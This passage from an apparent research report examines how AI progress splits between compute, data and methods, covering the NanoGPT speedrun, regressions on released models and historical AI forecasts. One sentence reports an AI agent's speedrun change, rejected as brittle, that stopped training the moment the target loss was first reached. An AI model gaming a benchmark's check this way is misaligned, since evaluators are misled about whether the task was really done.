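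Multiplied together, these two numbers give 44, but when the researchers moved from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both, efficiency rose only about 15-fold over six years, or by a factor of 1.57 a year. The two numbers are therefore not shares of one total. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, counting the data first leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the recipes, while counting the recipes first leaves about 4 for the data. Data then accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the doublings in efficiency, depending on the order. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute.

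The choice of tests also favours some data over others. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with everyday questions in English. Tests of programming might reverse the order. Recipes may have done worse than data because many changes to them since 2019 keep training stable in very large models or let them handle long texts, which brings almost no benefit in a small training run. The researchers made this point themselves. They also tuned little besides the learning rate.

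Filtering may help less as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage increases. In the image-and-text experiments of *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a popular filter that kept the best 10% of the data helped in short training runs but did harm in long ones, where the network saw each remaining example about 32 times. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same for language models with plenty of compute and a limited stock of text. Given enough training, the whole unfiltered pool beat every filter he selected. These results may not apply to a company that can find more good text, but they make it risky to apply the 12-fold gain to frontier models.

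Data doesn't fit neatly into either account of progress. Like the radio industry's vacuum tubes, the web is a component that other people made for their own purposes, and AI developers got it almost for nothing. Collecting more data is a matter of scale, but a filter is a method, and is often a small trained model. Companies also pay for data. According to Millidge, the labelling firms Scale AI and Surge AI each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly from AI laboratories. A developer can't order ten times more of the web, as it could with compute. Most of the collections in the grid experiment were different selections from the same web crawl.

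How developers use data can matter as much as its quality. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach looked at modern attempts to reproduce GPT-2. These attempts matched the smallest GPT-2's score on one test with less than a tenth of the original training tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained on a small dataset many times over, while the newer runs used each text once. Gundlach suspects that better data quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4.

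### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most changes to a model are too small to show up in any of these experiments, but hundreds of them might add up. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that records such changes one by one. Contributors try to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. Everyone uses the same text and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so a faster time can come only from a better recipe or better code.

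The research organisation METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, studied the competition in July. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. After the first 18 records or so, no single step contributed more than 8%.

The 33-fold gain in two years looks much faster than anything Gundlach and colleagues measured, partly because the competition started from an old recipe. Many of the early records only caught up with methods published since 2019. Gundlach estimates that the gain is about 1.6-fold a year when spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 came from running them faster. For 2019 to 2023, he calculates that the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain, while his team's ablations predict a 2.85-fold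 gain. The ablations probably missed some useful small changes, though part of the difference may come from tricks that only work in this competition.

In an earlier note, published in April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. By then the gain was 31-fold.

| Origin of the idea | Combined gain | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 | 55% |
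| Adapted, with significant changes | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the competition | 1.6 | 14% |

About 86% of the progress therefore came from methods that already existed elsewhere. Some of the inventions were also combinations. For example, a way of storing information about pairs of tokens combined a 2017 technique with an idea from DeepSeek. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, which suggests that there were fewer existing methods left to borrow. The early invention was Muon, an optimiser that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. One person made these classifications with the help of an AI system, so the boundaries between categories are rough.

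Imported ideas also took much less time. METR estimates that for each 1% of speed gained, a contributor spent about two hours on an imported change and roughly eight times as long on an invention. The imports look quick partly because someone else had already done the original research.

### What each improvement cost

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records totaling 9.8%. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' recollections. The adjusted estimates average about 16 hours of work per 1% for records since January 2025, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. For all the records together, they total about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

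These figures are probably too low. One contributor reported spending about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not assign to any record. Divided among his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out people who tried to set a record but never did.

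The cost of a 1% gain barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This is surprising because Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chips fell steeply. METR doubts that the cost would stay this steady over a wider range, and one halving of training time is a short record compared with 43 years of semiconductor history.

Both contributors had spent only around $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, and one of them told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This is unusually direct testimony about what limits progress, but the competition almost guarantees that answer because a complete training run takes under two minutes, so an idea costs very little to test. Testing a new recipe for a frontier model can cost millions of dollars, and a researcher working on one might say that compute is the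 bottleneck.

### What AI agents added

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task by itself, together with a human. In METR's classification, none of the four was a deep idea, though one agent found a setting that the software had been ignoring for months without any human noticing. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these four records.

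METR then ran its own test with six AI models, starting from record 78. Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Repeated timings showed that the apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came only from picking out lucky runs. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the first gain and 50% of the second. He rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the model being trained first reached the target.

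To compare agents with people, METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Both figures depend on a shaky estimate of how much money a human needs to achieve a 1% gain. If that amount is only $1,000, the horizons fall to $120 and $160, and if it is $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

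Experiments took up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by making small adjustments to the same few settings. In this case many cheap trials did not make up for a lack of new ideas, much as Arthur and Polak's program had not found an adder in a million steps. METR thinks that a better set-up would have made the agents cheaper but not much more successful. METR did not test people and agents working together. The test also left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out.

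## Statistical comparisons of released AI models

The largest AI models are far too expensive for experimenters to retrain with one part changed. But their test scores and release dates are public, as is the training compute for some of them, so analysts instead compare the finished models, in two main ways.

One way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a score and find the least compute that any model needed to reach it at different dates. If that amount falls from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP in two years, efficiency has risen about 3.2-fold a year. The method needs no theory of how compute affects performance, but few models have both a similar score and a known compute figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold gain, applied it to three reference models. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but for Megatron-LM, another language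 model, halving took 14.9 months. The method can also give absurd results, as in an example from a 2026 newsletter by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold in a year.

The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once. The 2024 study used a scaling law with time added:

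L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b describe how quickly the two parts of the loss shrink when N and D stay the same. From 231 models, the study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three.

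The study estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, which accounts for about 20 of the 34 doublings in effective compute. Better methods and data accounted for the other 14. The study also used Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of counting the factors. By this measure, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance, depending on the models compared.

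The equation assumes that methods improve efficiency equally at every scale. Versions with exponents that changed over time predicted the models' losses almost as well, so the data could not rule out efficiency gains that depend on scale, which Gundlach and colleagues later found in experiments.

### Estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year

The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a wider range for the halving time, 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Later central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year.

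Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled one cause of the uncertainty, which is that models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark (a standard test). They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then used the equation

C = k·ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. The answer depends heavily on the family:

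| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means extra compute adds little capability, so methods and data must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. They lacked the data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

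Epoch AI's newsletter, written by a researcher who also worked on the 2024 study, gives a guess of about 10-fold a year for the true figure, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but says it is somewhat reassuring that several approaches all point to rapid progress.

That agreement may not mean much, because similar numbers can have different causes. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes discusses nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.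 Measured in doublings, only about a third of that gain comes from learning methods. Byrnes has never trained a language model and his split is a guess, but comparing the cost of reaching the same score is not enough to produce a better one.

### Companies choose how much compute to use

These regressions have another problem that more data would not solve. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and developers can choose how large a model to train after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

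The direction of the regression's error depends on how much data developers with better methods choose to use. If they use the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data, and so underestimates progress in methods. If they stop at a modest size because they are already ahead, it underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress in methods. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between developer quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

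Whitfill also compares the regression with experiments. The 2024 study estimated β, the exponent on data, at about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress in data efficiency is b/β, so if b is right and β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. With the study's b of 0.036, data efficiency would then improve by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The 2024 study instead attributes the low exponent to most of its models falling in a range of compute where quite different scaling laws have similar slopes. The full ninefold correction is probably too large, since the grid experiment on recipes and data found a gain of 1.57-fold a year even in small models.

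Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes how much compute developers use without changing their methods. The American ban on chip exports is unsuitable because it changed both compute use and methods. DeepSeek designed its methods around the ban.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with part of this problem by allowing developers to differ. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance is the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, adjusted for lucky guesses. The equation is

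ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c·log₁₀c + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i.

Here y is the score, c is training compute, δ_t is the release period's effect, ν_j is the developer's effect, and ε_i is the remainder for the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. After allowing for compute and developer, models from the last of the three release periods score 0.69 higher than those from the first. A 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) would have added the same amount. Between the midpoints of the two periods, this shared gain is equivalent to increasing compute about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. However, models from the middle period already score 0.70 higher than those from the first, so the regression shows no further shared progress over roughly the last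 nine months. The estimates are imprecise, so this pause may not be real.

Compute efficiency varies much more between developers than between periods. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. However, Microsoft's Phi models, which are mostly small, were trained partly on text written by larger models, and the compute figures leave out those larger models. Even within one developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. Not all of this spread reflects skill, because some models may have been tuned for subjects on the test and ε_i also includes errors in the compute figures.

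Allowing for developers doesn't fully answer Whitfill's objection, because a company may still save its best recipe for its largest model.

### Why compute explains most of the frontier but a third of the variation

Mertens and colleagues applied the regression to two pairs of models. The first pair is the best model of the first period and the best model of the last. The second is an early model that scored at least 15% and the smallest later model from a major developer that also reached that score.

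| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of compute on log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. When Mertens and colleagues break down each model's score rather than the improvement between models, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They summarise this as 80–90% of frontier performance.

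Yet compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer and release period explain another 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. The two results are compatible because they involve compute gaps of very different sizes. Age similarly explains most of a child's growth between 5 and 15, but much less of the difference in height between pupils at the same school. A 5,000-fold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, and a tenfold increase to a gain of only 0.8. The 41-fold spread in efficiency within developers corresponds to about 1.3, so it can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute but not a 5,000-fold one.

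The frontier result is less certain than the percentages make it look. The estimate that ten times more compute adds 0.79 comes from all the models, most of them small. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times more compute adds only 0.47. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two-thirds, and the shared gain would be about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. As with Llama 3.1, a flatter slope means attributing less of the improvement to compute and more to methods. But random errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, and the figures for the largest closed models are guesses by outsiders.

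For GPT-4.5, one of those models, Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but a forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies only 3 to 6 × 10^26. With the lower figures and the original slope, compute would still contribute between 2.0 and 2.3, which is most of the improvement.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 matters more. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the parameters times the training tokens, which gives 10^25.8 FLOP for V3. That counts every parameter. Counting only the parameters V3 uses for each token gives about 3.3 × 10^24, or 18 times less. When they repeat the analysis without the guessed figures, V3 becomes the best model of the last period, and compute contributes 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5, or roughly a quarter. This estimate is rough, because correcting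 every mixture of experts would also change the slope. Still, the repeated analysis offers little support for the claim that compute drives the frontier.

### Small models that learn from large ones

For small models, the regression attributes the gain about equally to shared progress and to the developer. When small developers are included, the compute needed for a 15% score fell about 8,000-fold. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with the original as a teacher, and the 10^21.4 FLOP in the data evidently covers only the retraining. In a similar but earlier example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute.

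Epoch AI also notes that distillation does not reduce the compute needed for the first model to reach a new level of ability. A measured fall in the compute needed for a fixed score can therefore overstate how much methods have improved frontier models.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

If training compute drives AI progress, a better model should usually have used more of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was very likely an exception. It came out less than six months after GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model.

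On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 in its high setting scores 2.65. The difference corresponds to about 28 times more compute using their average k, and to between 16 and about 100 times more using the values for individual model families. Methods, or something else that training compute does not measure, therefore made up for GPT-5's smaller training run and added this gain on top.

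Part of the difference comes from the compute GPT-5 uses after training, when it reasons at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason, and report that frontier progress depends less on scale when these models are included, though scale remains the largest factor. Their data also end before GPT-5. Better post-training depends partly on resources, and k comes from models that had little of it, so the 28-fold figure is only a rough guide.

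*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that it did at least that well. In that narrow sense, GPT-4.5 was not a failure of scaling, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. An Epoch AI analyst believes that OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer.

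The comparison is evidence against the view that the largest training run always produces the best model. It is weaker evidence against a long-run link between compute and performance, because a new kind of training may give large gains at first but later need more compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. Outsiders can't properly check this, because companies have not published training compute for their closed 2026 models. Public figures for post-training compute are too scarce to establish a trend even for earlier models.

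### The compute behind new methods

The regressions treat methods and compute as separate causes, although researchers need compute to test methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

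The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs, or about 1/80,000 of the compute later used to train V3. The experiments for a method of predicting several tokens at once took almost 10,000 times as much compute as those for the Transformer. Nine innovations needed very little compute, mostly because they rearranged calculations without changing the result, but some of these needed many chips running together.

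Among the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. The price of compute fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. This resembles the rising research effort behind denser chips, but it doesn't show that new methods had become harder to find, because researchers with more GPUs may run larger experiments simply because they can.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have exceeded a limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have excluded about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 GPUs, the hardware used in the NanoGPT speedrun. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. But if current trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need almost no compute, about 10^24 FLOP.

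Half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. The Transformer would have fit easily under the GPT-2 compute cap, but the Chinchilla experiments, which used about 10^23 FLOP, would not have. Researchers under a cap could also have found ways to use less compute, so some of the excluded methods might have appeared anyway.

The larger omission from Barnett's totals is unpublished work, including failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything closed laboratories keep private. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A company that trains a smaller model with better methods may therefore have used more compute in total, mostly on runs that regressions on released models leave out.

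## Forecasts based on computing trends or on expected new ideas

Researchers have used computer prices to forecast AI since the 1970s. These prices are public, whereas AI companies keep much of their computing secret. Critics of the forecasts have mostly replied that AI lacked a necessary idea, and price trends can't predict when someone will have it. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

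### Moravec and McCarthy

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that computers were about a million times too slow for AI. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as edge detection, each on an image of a million points. Stanford's PDP-10 computer would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation. Moravec compared the situation to early flight, arguing that with a powerful enough engine even a shingle will fly, and designers can improve the wings afterwards. He thought electronics could close the gap within a decade.

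His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted it. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times more processing power. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's figures, a computer could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If speed were all that was missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate the method slowly.

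This is a good objection to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, but a weaker one to the view that slow computers delayed the discovery of better methods. At two days per image, a researcher can process fewer than 200 images a year, while AlexNet's training processed 108 million. McCarthy himself conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in computing power.

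Moravec's estimates changed over the years, as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Date of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, with a budget like the Apollo programme's | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with a budget like a weapons laboratory's | In about 20 years |
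| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The last row comes from a comparison with the retina in Moravec's (1998) *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

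Moravec found support for this figure in chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only 1/30 of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If it were 1/1,000, the same match would imply a brain about 30 times more powerful than he estimated.

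Moravec's historical evidence was better. The power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because funding shrank and research groups multiplied. It then doubled every year, reaching 500 million by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. The timing fits his argument, but he noted that methods changed too, because the newer programs learned from examples while programmers had written the older ones by hand.

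Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $1,599 that could perform about 8 × 10^13 floating-point operations a second, close to his target, though his instructions are not quite the same unit. But he wrongly expected that AI would not be developed until machines were cheap, since nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. Companies now spend far more than that on training a single model, because they can sell copies of it to millions of people. Moravec had predicted that large factory computers would train programs for many robots to copy, but he did not conclude that this would justify large budgets.

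McCarthy's view changed little. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", and that nobody could predict when the necessary ideas would arrive. He blamed the weakness of Go programs on a poor understanding of how people divide the board into parts and analyse each separately. Nine years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, after learning from games rather than from a theory of how people analyse the board. McCarthy was right that Go needed new ideas, but the ones that worked also used a lot of computation.

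His claim about old computers is hard to test, because he held that whenever a program needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers lack understanding. No success achieved with large computers could then count against the claim. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is in effect a reply to this attitude.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of insights

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the debate was about whether progress in AI would come from a few deep insights, which one team could find first, or from thousands of small improvements spread among many teams.

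Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had most of the key ideas decades early, but it did not become unusually productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The lost funding makes the example less clear, because Engelbart may still have had ideas to pursue when the money ran out.

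Yudkowsky relied more on human evolution. The human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. He inferred that modest changes in design can have enormous effects. He also guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, but he called this a rough estimate without real numbers to support it.

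In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after a live debate that year, Hanson replied that chimpanzees lack enough culture to accumulate discoveries, which could explain the gap in ability between them and humans without any great difference in brain design. He added that new AI designs were almost always rearrangements of older ones, and that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He thus treated both recombination and greater computing resources as sources of progress in AI.

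A later review on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored the debate's predictions and put Hanson slightly ahead overall. It gave Yudkowsky a point on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising, and a smaller one for expecting AI before computer emulations of human brains. It favored Hanson on computing power and on whether AI designs would converge enough for one team's improvements to help the others.

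The comments show how uncertain such scoring is. One reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 Transformer paper than from a shipment of modern chips. Another thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning should have failed, since it relies on general training rather than knowledge entered by hand. The evidence from experiments on language models is also mixed. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the gain came from the Transformer, which looks like a deep insight, but most records in the NanoGPT speedrun were small improvements, which seems to fit Hanson's picture.

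### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected that before any AI transformed the economy, slightly worse AI would already have had large effects. He had earlier predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* opens with Hanson's version of this view, in which gears lead to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

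Yudkowsky argued that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane showed that a small team can cross a threshold others have failed to reach. Christiano replied that the 1903 machine had almost no economic value. Engineers had to improve it greatly before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry with many competitors. They also disagreed about AlphaGo. Christiano accepted that it came earlier than expected, but thought such a jump was possible only because so few people had been investing in Go programs. If he is right, jumps should become rarer as more money goes into AI.

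Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one prediction to disagree on, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at gold-medal level. The result surprised both men, and someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a small shift. Progress was fast but did not come in a sudden jump, since a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level a year earlier.

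### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts tried to replace such examples with a survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The survey measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

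AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found sudden jumps equal to more than ten years of progress in 20 of the trends, and to more than a century in 15. Many of these jumps depended on a doubtful reading of the earlier trend, and only ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century. Because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, it treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

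Several of the ten events that Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history* involved a threshold. Planes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Once their range was long enough, the transatlantic speed record reflected all of that earlier progress at once. The steamship Great Eastern was about five times heavier than any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve, which fits the data on warships better.

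Nuclear weapons were about 2,000 times as powerful per kilogram as the best earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. They depended on both a newly discovered physical effect and the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bomb is therefore a poor example for crediting progress only to ideas or only to resources. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technical progress, and that people wrongly attribute the sudden jump to physics alone. Another objected that one can make almost any jump disappear by choosing a convenient measure and period.

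AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years from AlexNet, or in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The AlexNet result is less informative than it sounds, because the error rate could not have fallen far enough to count as a ten-year jump. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it by 10.5 points in 2012, to 15.3%, which is about 4.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump of ten years beyond the one year expected would have required a fall of 26.4 points, more than the entire 2011 error rate. In a field that already moves quickly, progress can be startling and still fall far short of ten years by this measure.

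The survey is good evidence that technologies sometimes jump, but that jumps are not the norm. It can't show whether AI will be one of the technologies that jump.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that updated Moravec's approach for neural networks. It estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Whereas Moravec had estimated the speed needed to run a mind, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one, in four steps.

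1. **Compute required.** Cotra took the brain's power as about 10^15 FLOP a second, with wide uncertainty, and used it to build several estimates, or anchors. The compute that a brain performs in growing up, over about 10^9 seconds, gives 10^24 FLOP. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution give about 10^41. Between these are estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which depend on how long the network must work before it gets feedback. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.
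2. **Hardware prices.** The cost of a given amount of compute halves about every 2.5 years.
3. **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the figure doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy.
4. **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit.

The result was a median date of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Cotra knew that efficiency in image recognition had improved faster than her fourth step assumed, but she expected slower gains on a task that nobody could yet do, because researchers could not optimise for it directly.

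A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that step. Suppose that training transformative AI with 2025 methods would take 10^34 FLOP, and that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. A billion dollars then buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The requirement is 25 million times larger, a gap of 24.6 doublings. Falling prices provide 0.4 doublings a year. Growth in spending provides another 0.5 a year until 2041, when spending reaches $256 billion and stops growing, and improvements in algorithms have to close the rest of the gap.

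| Time for better methods to halve the compute required | Doublings a year from methods | Year in which the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2066 |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 2048 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 2043 |
| 1 year | 1 | 2038 |
| 8.4 months | 1.43 | 2036 |

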